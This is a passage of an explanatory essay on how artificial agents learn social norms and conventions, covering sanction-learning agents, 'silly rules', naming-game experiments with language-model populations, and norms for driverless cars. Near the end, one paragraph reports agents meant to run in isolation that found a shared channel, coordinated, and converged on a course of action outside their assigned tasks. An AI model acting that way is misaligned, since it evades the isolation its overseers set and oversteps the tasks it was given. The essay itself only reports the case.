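Sampling probably made this worse. Suppose a cleaner is 80 per cent confident of an obligation that takes 25 steps to fulfil, and draws a new set of norms every ten steps. To finish, it has to draw the obligation all three times, and the probability of that is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. If the other cleaner sees it fail this often and becomes only 50 per cent confident, its own chance of finishing is 12.5 per cent. Each of its failures then gives the first cleaner a reason to doubt the obligation too. Lower expectations and lower compliance reinforce each other in this way, and in the experiment even agents who had started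 out certain of the obligations eventually forgot them.

The loop can also create norms where none existed. In another experiment, three agents started with no experienced agents to copy. When one happened to try out a rule, the others took its behaviour as a sign that the rule was in force and became more likely to follow it themselves. Over 300 steps, the three came to agree on a set of norms without punishment or discussion.

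Many of the norms they agreed on were useless. Among the most common were a rule against moving when the river is very dirty and an obligation on egalitarians to clean it, which each apparently emerged in 8 of the 13 runs. (The paper prints the frequency as "0.61%", which makes sense only as a fraction.) In about 6 runs, the agents agreed not to move while facing east. Agents can settle on useless rules because they mind breaking any rule they believe in, whatever its purpose.

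*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), which studies societies of language models, argues that researchers shouldn't infer that a norm has emerged from converging behaviour alone and should also observe the agents' expectations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan could observe these, since their agents store their beliefs as explicit probabilities. But these beliefs concern only whether others comply, so the model includes Bicchieri's empirical expectations but not her normative ones. The violation cost stands in for everything else that makes people feel bound by a norm.

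### What the wish to comply leaves out

The violation cost is the model's most convenient assumption, because a high enough cost makes almost any set of norms stable once everyone believes in it, including a harmful set. The agents' shared beliefs then coordinate them much as the signal does in a correlated equilibrium. But if an agent's violation cost is zero, learning that others leave its apples alone gives it no reason to leave theirs alone. It can keep its own apples and take theirs as well, and nobody in these experiments would punish it. "Sanction anyone who breaks a norm" was one of the 68 candidate norms, but not one of the five that the experienced agents practised.

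Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledged that they had studied how agents learn what the norms are, rather than why agents obey them. They thought the second question matters less for machines, because designers can often build machines to comply. That is reasonable when one designer controls all the machines, but less reassuring when several companies have built them or when some of the other agents are people.

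### Learning what a group punishes

Sanctions can supply both evidence of a norm and a motive to follow it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn from sanctions. Every agent finds out about every sanction, as if dashboard cameras recorded each honk and uploaded it to a shared database.

Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that looks at a picture of the scene and estimates the probability Ψ that a member of the group would punish the agent in it. Whenever one agent is close enough to punish another, everyone's classifier gets a new example, with *z* equal to 1 if the agent punished and 0 if it didn't. Training reduces the loss

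−*z* log Ψ − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ).

If Ψ was 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the agent punished and 2.30 if it didn't, and the classifier changes much more in the second case.

The agents also have a built-in motive to punish as the group does. An agent that punishes receives a bonus *α* when Ψ is at least one half and a penalty *β* when Ψ is lower. In the main experiments, *β* was twice *α*. Agents learn to comply, without being programmed to, because being punished reduces their reward.

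The way the classifier is trained helps explain how a norm can grow out of random behaviour. Agents pass up most opportunities to punish, so the researchers gave the punished and unpunished examples equal total weight. As a result, an accurate classifier puts Ψ above one half for anything the group punishes more often than average, even if the group rarely punishes it. Suppose that early in training, agents happen to punish idlers at 6 per cent of opportunities and workers at 4 per cent. The classifier will then predict punishment for idlers and not for workers. Agents therefore receive a bonus for punishing idlers and a penalty for punishing workers, so the gap widens. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

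They tested it on a berry field with 16 agents. Berries are red, green or blue, and agents can replant a patch in another colour. Eight agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight have the same preference for green. A patch ripens at a rate proportional to the number of patches of its colour, so a colour's total growth is proportional to the square of its share. An evenly mixed field therefore grows only 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 as many berries as a field of a single colour. If the agents eat whatever ripens, an all-blue field is worth more than twice as much to them as the mixed one, even though none of them prefers blue.

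The agents face two problems. The first, which the researchers call the start-up problem, is agreeing on a colour, since planting red while others plant green achieves nothing. The second is the free-rider problem, in which each agent would rather eat while others plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can see what it has been doing. They can zap it with a beam that freezes it for 25 steps, and if it is zapped again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points.

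Over 20 runs, the dominant colour took up more than half the field on average when agents had the classifier. These agents also earned more in total than ordinary reinforcement learners, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They did better because they aimed their punishment more consistently; the total number of zaps hardly changed. A second game, in which agents had to agree which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, gave similar results over 10 runs, though with more zapping.

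Some groups settled on blue. After chance early on led agents to punish anyone who wasn't planting blue, they kept each other planting it, although all 16 agents would have done at least as well with red or green.

The researchers also removed parts of the system in the pollution game. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves still beat ordinary learners, but by less than agents with the full system did. The classifier also had to stop learning partway through training. When it kept learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but one possibility is that once agents stop free-riding, nobody punishes it any more, so the classifier gets no new examples and stops classifying it as wrong.

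Freezing the classifier prevents the forgetting but also stops the agent from recognising a new norm. For example, after Sweden switched to driving on the right in September 1967, a car with a frozen classifier would have kept honking at everyone who drove on the right.

### Silly rules

Human societies have plenty of rules with no obvious use, much like the agents' agreement not to move while facing east. The Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, make their arrows only with dark feathers and smoke the feathers over a fire, although neither practice seems to help an arrow fly. The others mock the one man who uses bright feathers. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, took this example from ethnographers and called such rules "silly", meaning only that nobody else directly gains when a person follows one. The people who follow a silly rule may still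 care about it deeply.

One explanation for silly rules is that they provide evidence about whether a group enforces its important rules. Suppose you have just moved to a village and want to know whether your neighbours would stand up for you if someone robbed you. You could get some evidence without waiting for a robbery by noticing whether they tell people off for wearing the wrong hat.

In the model, members of a group of 100 agents meet repeatedly in pairs. One plays a possible victim and the other a bystander, while an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members are punishers, who signal in advance that they will punish violations, and the outsider complies only if the bystander is one of them. If the rule is important, the victim gets 1 when the outsider complies and −1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. Members can leave for good at any time and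 get 0 from then on, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers. Interactions over silly rules are added to those over important rules.

Suppose 60 per cent of a group's members are punishers, but a shock has left members unsure of this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this uncertainty as if each member had seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. The estimate is still 1.2/2 = 60 per cent, but meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3 = 40 per cent, so a member may leave a good group after a little bad luck. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, she sees ten bystanders for every important interaction, and her estimate stabilises before she has risked much.

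The simulations, with 1,000 groups for each setting, supported this. When signalling was a small enough burden, about 75 per cent of the groups in which nine in ten interactions involved silly rules survived 250 important interactions per member, with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules were less likely to survive, and those that did had lost most of their members. When the researchers cut the true share of punishers to 40 per cent, so that leaving was the right decision, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, because the rules again helped members find out what the true share was.

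Getting this information reduces members' payoffs. A member is the victim half the time, so when 60 per cent of the group are punishers, an important interaction is worth (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.1 to her on average. If she is a punisher and signalling reduces her payoff by 0.02 each time, she keeps 0.08 in a group with no silly rules. With nine silly interactions for every important one, she loses 0.2 to signalling, more than the 0.1 she gains, and would be better off leaving. Accordingly, when members were already confident of each other and each signal reduced payoffs by 0.02, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed rapidly. The argument applies only to rules that are easy to follow and enforce, in groups whose members have reason to be unsure of each other.

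### Practice at punishing

In that model, agents knew from the start how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* that silly rules also help agents learn how to punish. Their agents foraged among 24 kinds of berry worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then an agent might have eaten many other berries, so it had little chance of working out which kind had poisoned it.

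A taboo can solve this problem for an agent that never understands the poison. When an agent ate a forbidden berry, the others saw it change colour. If it was then zapped, it lost 35 points and the zapper gained a net 15, while an agent that zapped an innocent one lost 20. A forbidden berry was worth at most 4 points, so an agent did better to avoid it once the probability of punishment was above 4/35, or about 11 per cent. But the agents began by moving and zapping more or less at random, and they had nothing to fear from breaking the taboo until others had learned to find and hit offenders.

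The researchers compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with an additional taboo on a harmless one. Groups with no taboo never learned to avoid the poison, and groups with two taboos avoided it better than groups with one. An agent that eats at random breaks a rule about once in 24 berries with one taboo and once in 12 with two, so the second taboo gives agents twice as much early practice at punishing. Later in training, the groups with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. They were also less likely to go back to zapping innocent agents.

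The effect on total earnings was more limited. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and found a clear advantage for the silly rule in the third and fourth, but it had gone by the end. Each correct punishment lowered the group's total by 20 points and each mistaken one by 55, and punishing someone for eating a harmless berry had no direct benefit. The advantage tended to be larger with more agents, more kinds of berry or slower poison, though it didn't grow steadily. The version published in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, likewise attributes the benefit to agents learning how to enforce and comply with norms in general.

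This is decent evidence that an arbitrary rule can speed up learning, but the experiment made enforcement easier than it usually is. The environment marked every offender, so agents didn't have to work out what the rules were, and it rewarded them for punishing. In a real queue, someone who tells off a queue-jumper gets no reward. The experiment also doesn't show that groups would adopt silly rules because of these benefits, since the researchers supplied the rules.

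### Two ways to learn a norm

Inferring norms from behaviour and learning them from sanctions have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Vinitsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What others do | Whom others punish |
| Experience needed | About 300 steps | Around 100 million steps |
| Knowledge supplied | A list of possible norms and a model of the world | A visible sign of what each agent has been doing |
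| Built-in motive | To comply with norms | To punish as the group does |
| Typical mistakes | Accepting norms that nobody follows | Settling on a bad norm, or forgetting a good one |

Part of the difference in experience arises because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner had an easier task. It already knew how its world worked and what the others wanted, and it joined a group that already had norms. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to learn to see, move and aim while the norm was still forming. Still, a household robot couldn't make 100 million attempts at learning a family's rules, so some kind of inference seems necessary.

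Each method works best where the other works poorly. When everyone obeys a rule, there are no punishments to learn from, but the uniform behaviour is strong evidence that the rule exists. If people often break the rule, their behaviour is poor evidence for it, but the angry reactions of others may make it obvious, so a sensible newcomer would use both methods. Sanctions also needn't be harsh to be informative. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) cites work by Tzeng and co-authors in which agents that told each other what to do, or hinted at it, established norms faster than agents that relied on sanctions alone.

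### Language models as newcomers

These are older systems, and much of the recent work uses language models. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), for example, describes a simulation in which language models share a resource without being given the payoffs, so they have to learn the consequences of harvesting and punishing from experience. Language models are trained on text that describes many human norms, so it is hard to tell whether a model learned a norm from its group or from its training data.

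In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making up 50 arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag or moving only on certain turns. A newcomer with its own errand to run enters a simulated café, shop or similar place, where the other agents already know the norm. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X for one step, which everybody can see. At least one of the others always breaks it, so the newcomer always has a sanction to learn from. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, then runs new errands without further learning. These errands are designed so that the shortest route always breaks the norm.

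They tested seven language models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model completed its errands without a violation in 55.3 per cent of tests. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving a red X themselves, but they learned little from watching others comply or get punished. Training them to predict which actions the norm allowed, for themselves and for others, helped somewhat, but they still learned little from others' behaviour.

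Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's much simpler agent learned norms from the behaviour of others alone. Two advantages over the language models may explain its success. It had a list of 68 possible norms that included the right ones, whereas a language model has to come up with "queue in a zigzag" without a list. It also assumed that a rule binding on the others was binding on it too. The results from NormGym don't show whether the language models failed to come up with the right norms or failed to assume that the norms applied to them, and the two failures would call for different remedies.

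A red X also may not show which rule someone has broken. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that sanctions often don't, and found that arbitrary rules are especially hard for language models to learn from observation in such cases. In the berry field, everyone could see that an idler was grey. But a newcomer to a café who gets a disapproving look may have sat in the wrong chair, used the wrong door or spoken too loudly, and will have to see several more people get the same look to find out which.

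## Conventions in populations of language models

In the naming game, people earn money by giving a face the same name as their partner does. The group starts without a convention and has to create one, whereas a newcomer to a café has to learn a norm that the others already follow. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025.

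In the main experiments, 24 agents, all copies of one model, chose among ten letters. At each step, the researchers picked two agents at random. If both chose the same letter, each gained 100 points; otherwise, each lost 50. An agent's prompt contained the rules, the ten letters in an order reshuffled each time, and a record of its last five interactions, showing both agents' letters and its own points. Points depended only on whether the letters matched, so an agent's best choice was the letter its partner was most likely to choose.

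In the prompt, the researchers described a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asked which letter Player 1 should pick. They didn't mention a population or that the partner would keep changing. They told the model to think step by step but to give its answer before its reason, and they capped replies at six tokens (word fragments). The model therefore had to choose a letter without first writing out any reasoning.

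The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, several letters were about equally common at first, and then one quickly took over and became the population's single choice. Agreement took no more than 15 population rounds, a unit that adjusts for the number of agents, except with Llama 2, which was slower. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement in about as many population rounds as smaller ones, although each agent had access to at most its own last five interactions.

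### A preference that first choices don't reveal

When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, their populations consistently settled on A. Individual agents with no memory also overwhelmingly chose A, so the agents would mostly have matched without responding to each other's choices, much as people brush their teeth whether or not others do.

When the only options were Q and M, agents with no memory chose M about half the time, yet most populations settled on it.

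| Model | Agents with no memory that chose M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Claude's result is weak evidence of a preference, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The results for the three Llama models are much too uneven to be chance. Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less often than Q at first, so their first choices can't explain why M always won.

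Llama 3.1's responses to different histories show where the preference comes from. After one interaction, an agent nearly always chose whatever its partner had just chosen. Which letter was which began to matter once its partners had chosen different letters. An agent that chose M when its partner chose Q, and then Q when its next partner chose M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout this history, the agent chose Q 45 per cent of the time, rather than the 85 per cent expected if it treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time in their third interaction, having shown no clear preference in the first two.

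A simplified calculation shows how such a preference can decide the outcome. Suppose each agent goes by its last two partners. If they chose the same letter, the agent follows them, and if they chose different letters, it picks M 60 per cent of the time. (Llama 3.1's average in such cases was about 62 per cent.) When a share *x* of a large population chooses M, the next share is

*x*² + 0.6 × 2*x*(1 − *x*) = 1.2*x* − 0.2*x*².

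Starting from an even split, the share choosing M rises to 55, 60 and then 65 per cent, and keeps rising until everyone chooses M.

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and conclude that researchers need to test groups of agents as well as single ones. Single agents do show the preference, but only in how they respond to certain histories. To predict what a group will do, researchers also need to know how often each history comes up. For example, Llama 3.1 agents leaned very slightly towards Q in their second interaction, so a researcher who tested only one-interaction histories might have predicted the wrong winner.

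The bias persisted with two other versions of the prompt and also appeared with names made of random characters. Its strength depended on the names. Llama 3 populations settled on X rather than Y, and on Alice rather than Bob, in all 40 runs, but on F rather than J in only 24, which could easily be chance.

### Overturning a convention

The researchers tested how firmly populations hold their conventions. They started with agents whose memories contained only successful matches on one letter, then added committed agents that always chose the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned each convention.

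| Model | Population | To replace Q with M | To replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 | 16 |

Populations of Claude agents switched conventions when about a fifth of their members were committed to the alternative, close to the quarter needed in groups of people playing the naming game. The other models resembled people much less. A single committed agent was enough to move 48 Llama 3 agents from Q to M. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q for M with no committed agents, while Llama 2 populations gave up M only when a two-thirds majority was committed to Q.

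Q and M have the same payoffs, so neither is risk-dominant, and the differences must come from how the models respond to mixed evidence. The simplified calculation gives the same kind of asymmetry. If a large population has settled on Q, a committed group of any size promoting M will eventually convert it. If the population has settled on M, a committed group promoting Q must make up more than a sixth of the population to convert it.

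The figures are approximate because, for three of the models, the researchers required the change to happen within 30 population rounds, and a smaller group might have succeeded with more time. They tested Llama 3 with a shorter memory and over a different period, and ran each of its experiments three times instead of ten, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

A threshold measured in 24 agents may also not apply to a thousand. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, found that the share of committed agents needed can rise or fall as the population grows, before levelling off above a certain size. The study builds on the group's earlier work on how population size affects agreement. In a small population, the agents' memories overlap heavily, so a few chance choices can lead everyone to adopt the same convention, and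 the threshold may differ from run to run. Chance matters less in a large population, and the models' preferences between conventions matter more.

The same study found that a population may abandon a convention easily for one alternative but strongly resist another. It can sometimes reach the resisted alternative by adopting the easier one first, which takes a smaller committed group than a direct change would. Such indirect routes were uncommon, but they mean that a designer can't show a convention is secure by testing it against a single rival.

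### Memory and who meets whom

Agents can't build on precedents they don't remember. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested this with groups of ten agents that chose among ten made-up labels for 200 rounds. The agents ran on downloadable models with 1.1 to 32 billion parameters. They met at random and remembered their last 0, 3 or 10 interactions. The table shows how many runs out of nine ended with all ten agents choosing the same label.

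| Model | No memory | 3 interactions | 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Yi-1.5, 6 billion | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With some memory, groups of the middle-sized Qwen model reached agreement at some point in every run, but they lost it again in 12 of 18 runs. Groups of the smaller and larger Qwen models kept it every time, so stability doesn't simply increase with model size. A longer memory doesn't always help either, since the middle-sized model did worse with more memory.

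The effect of memory also depends on who can meet whom. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on each of eight networks in which every agent had three neighbours. In some networks, short paths connected all the agents. The others, which the researchers call centralised, had tight clusters or longer paths between agents. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. The researchers ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 interactions each.

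Longer memories slowed the agents down on the decentralised networks but helped them settle sooner on the centralised ones. However, the centralised networks tended to settle into several local conventions, like the groups of people who named faces on a ring, so settling sooner was not an improvement. Agents inside a cluster matched their partners more often than agents that linked different parts of the network, whose neighbours followed different conventions, so that no single letter could match them all.

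In many systems of AI agents, software decides which agents exchange messages, and it can take their past behaviour into account. Saab and Abdallah tested a rule that pairs only agents with similar preferences, meaning the probabilities an agent gives to each label. Such a rule can create a feedback loop in which agents that prefer different labels stop meeting, see nothing that might change their preferences, and become more settled in their own group's convention.

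They tried the rule on mixed groups of four models, then changed one part of it at a time. The results below are for agents with some memory.

| Who meets | Runs that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Only agents with similar preferences | 21 of 126 |
| The same agents in each round, with partners at random | 31 of 126 |
| The same number of pairs, with agents and partners at random | 78 of 126 |

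Random partners helped a little, but spreading the conversations among all the agents helped much more, because the similarity rule had left some agents without a partner for very long periods. The longest any agent in a group went without a conversation averaged 133 rounds under the rule and 20 when the pairs were fully random. Even when every agent had a partner in every round, a preference for similar partners could still keep a group divided.

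Frequent contact between different models didn't always unite mixed groups either, even when each model could agree with its own copies. Sugden's point about shared ways of extending a precedent may help explain this. Copies of one model presumably extend a precedent in almost the same way, whereas different models may extend the same precedent differently. Experiments with identical agents could therefore make agreement look easier than it will be among agents from several companies.

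A third feature of memory is how an agent stores what it has learned. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, studied this with pairs of agents running on a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. One agent saw which of four objects was the target and sent a message in meaningless symbols, and the other had to pick out the target. There were eight objects in all, so the pair needed a shared code. All agents saw their last 20 interactions, and some could also keep a notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after each round.

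With 25 possible messages, agents with notebooks reached 87 per cent accuracy by the end, compared with 25 per cent from guessing. Agents without notebooks did worse once the number of messages grew too large. But in a separate comparison with 27 possible messages, agents finished at about 65 per cent with or without a notebook. Agents that kept a list of ten numbered entries finished at only 53 per cent, because old entries piled up and contradicted newer ones. The most accurate pairs in that comparison, at 83 per cent, could both read a public table of the codes that had worked so far. Each setup had only three runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

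### Whether the models remember the game

The training data of language models includes a great deal about coordination games, including published naming experiments. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agents in Flint Ashery and colleagues' study might be reproducing this training data instead of creating conventions. They gave 14 models the game's rules, ten times each, and asked what the rules resembled. Most of the models usually identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked. Many also predicted that the players would converge on one choice.

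Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the matched letter after a success, which would make repetition trivial. This second objection seems weaker, because the original study's prompts offer every letter each time. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended the rule as a standard part of the naming game. They added that if every agent stuck to the first letter it matched on, different pairs would stick to different letters and the population would never agree.

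The main objection is that the models were acting out a remembered experiment on populations. The reply reports that each model was asked five times whether it was facing one player or a whole population, and every model answered "one player" every time. Models recalling a population experiment would be expected to answer that they were in a population. The reply also notes that the existing literature does not establish whether Q or M should win. Nor would a model repeating a story about stable conventions be expected to give in to a committed minority, or to drop Q spontaneously as Llama 3.1 did.

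The two sides are partly answering different questions. Training could well have taught the models to repeat whatever works and to switch after a failure. A population that follows this rule can come to agree even if no member knows the population exists. The reply makes a good case that the models don't recite the outcome, but it doesn't show that they work out the rule from the payoffs. People may also rely on what they have been taught. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

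A better test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes the wrong one. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed five well-known experiments in this way and ran them on 12 downloadable models. In the altered naming game, agents earn points for *not* matching. In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points out of 100, and so should reject anything lower. Only one model, the only one with special training in reasoning, adopted this threshold. Two others moved part of the way towards it, two moved in the wrong direction, and three never developed a clear threshold. Bargaining is a different task from matching names, but this result makes it harder to assume that a model follows the payoffs just because it behaves sensibly in a familiar game.

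### Shared preferences

Agents can also match because they start with the same preferences, as the Llama 3 agents did with the letter A. Bin Tareaf's naming game had 24 agents and ten names, like the original, but at first it showed every agent the names in the same order. Agents that all tended to pick from the top of a list could then agree without learning anything from each other. His simulation also counted any unreadable reply as a vote for the first name, which made such agreement even easier.

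He then gave each agent its own random order and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. Seven of the eight models he tested this way still formed conventions, but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. The eighth no longer formed them reliably. Because he made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much each contributed. Still, the slowdown shows that much of the original speed came from the shared list, though most of the models could reach agreement without it.

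This doesn't undermine Flint Ashery and colleagues' main result, since they shuffled the letters for each agent at every interaction. Saab and Abdallah shuffled their labels too, and their runs without memory give an estimate of how much agreement shared preferences alone can produce. Two agents that choose at random from ten labels match 10 per cent of the time. At the end of the runs without memory, between 21 and 26 per cent of pairs matched, depending on the model. So the agents did prefer some labels, but not strongly enough for any of the 45 groups to agree without its members seeing what their partners had chosen.

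### Expectation or imitation

An agent that learns from its partners' choices may be forming an expectation about the next partner, or it may just be copying. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their agents' choices with two simple learning rules. Under reinforcement learning, an agent prefers the letters that have earned it the most. Under fictitious play, it expects partners to go on choosing as they have so far. If a share *b* of its remembered partners chose a letter, choosing that letter is worth

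100*b* − 50(1 − *b*) = 150*b* − 50.

Suppose an agent has chosen P three times, and its partners chose P, Q and Q. Under fictitious play, Q is worth 50 and P is worth 0, so the agent should switch to Q. Under reinforcement learning, both are worth 0, because P has earned nothing overall and the agent has never tried Q, so it has no reason to switch. Fictitious play described the agents' choices well, and the researchers concluded that the agents were acting on beliefs about their partners.

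But the value of a letter under fictitious play always rises with *b*, so the rule picks the letter that past partners chose most often. An agent that copied the most common letter among its partners' recorded choices, without forming any expectation, would pick the same one. The prompt also included an instruction to decide which letter was most likely to succeed, which encourages prediction. The comparison is decent evidence that the agents respond more to what their partners did than to what has worked for them, but it can't show whether they form beliefs about what partners will do or just copy what partners did.

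In the original study, Llama 3.1 wasn't simply repeating the most common letter in its record. When an agent had chosen Q twice while its partners chose Q and then M, its record contained Q three times and M once, but it chose M next 94 per cent of the time. It may have concluded that partners were moving to M, or it may have repeated the last letter in the record, which was M because the record lists the partner's choice after the agent's own. The last letter is the more likely choice in seven of the eight histories that Flint Ashery and colleagues report for the third interaction. Listing the partner's choice first would be an easy way to check whether position matters.

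The tendency to follow partners doesn't seem to be a general habit of continuing a pattern in the text. Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 before it was trained to follow instructions, using two random strings as names. After a match, this version repeated its choice 47 per cent of the time for one string and 69 per cent for the other. The finished model repeated its choice 99 per cent of the time with Q and M. The different names may explain some of this gap, but it is very large.

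A clearer test would keep the letters in an agent's record the same but change what the agent has reason to expect, for example by telling it that its next partner comes from another population. An agent that uses its record as evidence should then rely on it less, since the other population may follow a different convention, whereas an agent that merely copies should behave as before. Flint Ashery and colleagues' prompts couldn't reveal this difference because they always described the same single partner. The result also isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because agents that think they have only one partner can't have common knowledge of what a population does. The researchers use a looser definition, under which a convention is the choice that everyone expects when other choices would work equally well.

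The naming game is also a poor test of normative expectations, because the prompt contains no information about what anyone approves of and matching is in each agent's interest anyway. One could study these expectations by running a version of Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator experiments on language models, with points in place of money. If a model gave up points only after learning that others both complied and approved, it would behave as Bicchieri's theory predicts. It might still be repeating descriptions of people from its training data, so the test would work best with an invented norm.

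### How far the results extend

Most of these experiments used models that were old or small by the standards of late 2026. The version of Claude in the original study dates from June 2024. Flint and colleagues later used four downloadable models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and Bin Tareaf ran all of his models on a single consumer graphics card. Talebirad and colleagues used a newer model but studied pairs rather than populations. More capable models may well behave differently, especially if they can reason before answering. More reasoning greatly changed Claude Opus 5's choices in Hayler and colleagues' game with a stranger.

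The agents also do not reliably predict what people would do. Across his five experiments, Bin Tareaf found that models resembled people mainly at the start. In a game where four players could contribute to a common pool, eight of 11 models made first contributions close to people's, but none matched people's final level. Small changes in presentation could have large effects. Listing two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, and describing the agents' personas in a table instead of a sentence stopped another model from forming conventions at all. Even so, after more than 9,000 runs, convention formation was the only finding he classed as robust.

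Agents have also developed conventions outside experiments of this kind. Flint and colleagues mention agents that should have been running in isolation but discovered a channel they could all use. They developed conventions for communicating and coordinating within hours, and within days they had converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. Evidently agents can take cues from each other without a prompt that rewards them for matching. But we can't tell from this case whether they expected each other to comply, copied what they read, or shared the same inclinations, because that would require changing what some of them saw.

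## Designing AI systems that follow social norms

An AI system that works among people will encounter their norms even if its designers didn't plan for it. The designers have to decide, among other things, whose behaviour the system should fit in with, how sure it must be that a norm exists, and what it should do when other people stop complying. Driverless cars are the most instructive case so far, because they already negotiate with strangers all day and one company recently changed how its cars do this.

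### What people do and what they approve of

When two cars reach a four-way stop in California at the same moment, the one on the left is supposed to yield. In practice the more assertive driver usually goes first, as the reporter Katherine Bindley explained in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). Waymo's robotaxis used to let the other driver go every time, but now they are more likely to take their turn.

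Waymo made the change deliberately. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quoted Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, as saying that the company needed "confidently assertive" cars to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line to pass it, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. A person would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

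The designer of a self-driving car can look to the law, to what drivers do, or to what people think drivers ought to do. These can conflict. At a stop sign on a quiet street, the law requires a full stop, but many Californians slow down and roll through. Cossette Drossler, who grew up in San Francisco, told Bindley that she does this when it's safe. She doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk of rolling through. So people may not accept a habit in a machine even if they accept it in each other.

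A self-driving car that copies what people do may also copy their violations. Witnesses have seen Waymos change lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno stopped one after an illegal U-turn. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and to stop fully at stop signs. These incidents don't show that the cars learned to break the rules from people, since an ordinary software fault could also cause an illegal U-turn. A car that instead follows only what people approve of may end up the slowest on the road, because drivers may sincerely approve of a speed limit that they all exceed.

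The difference between a convention and a social norm suggests when a self-driving car should copy local drivers. When two cars reach a four-way stop at the same time, the main thing is that both follow the same rule about who goes first, so the self-driving car needs to know what drivers there usually do. At a stop sign with no other car in sight, it has no one to coordinate with. Rolling through would save a few seconds but could injure a pedestrian the car failed to detect, so it has no good reason to copy drivers who roll through, however common the habit is.

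### The car that always gives way

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyse what happens when pedestrians know that a car will stop. A crosswalk is a game of chicken, in which the pedestrian chooses whether to step out and the driver chooses whether to yield. He concluded that pedestrians will be able to step out with impunity because automated cars will avoid risk.

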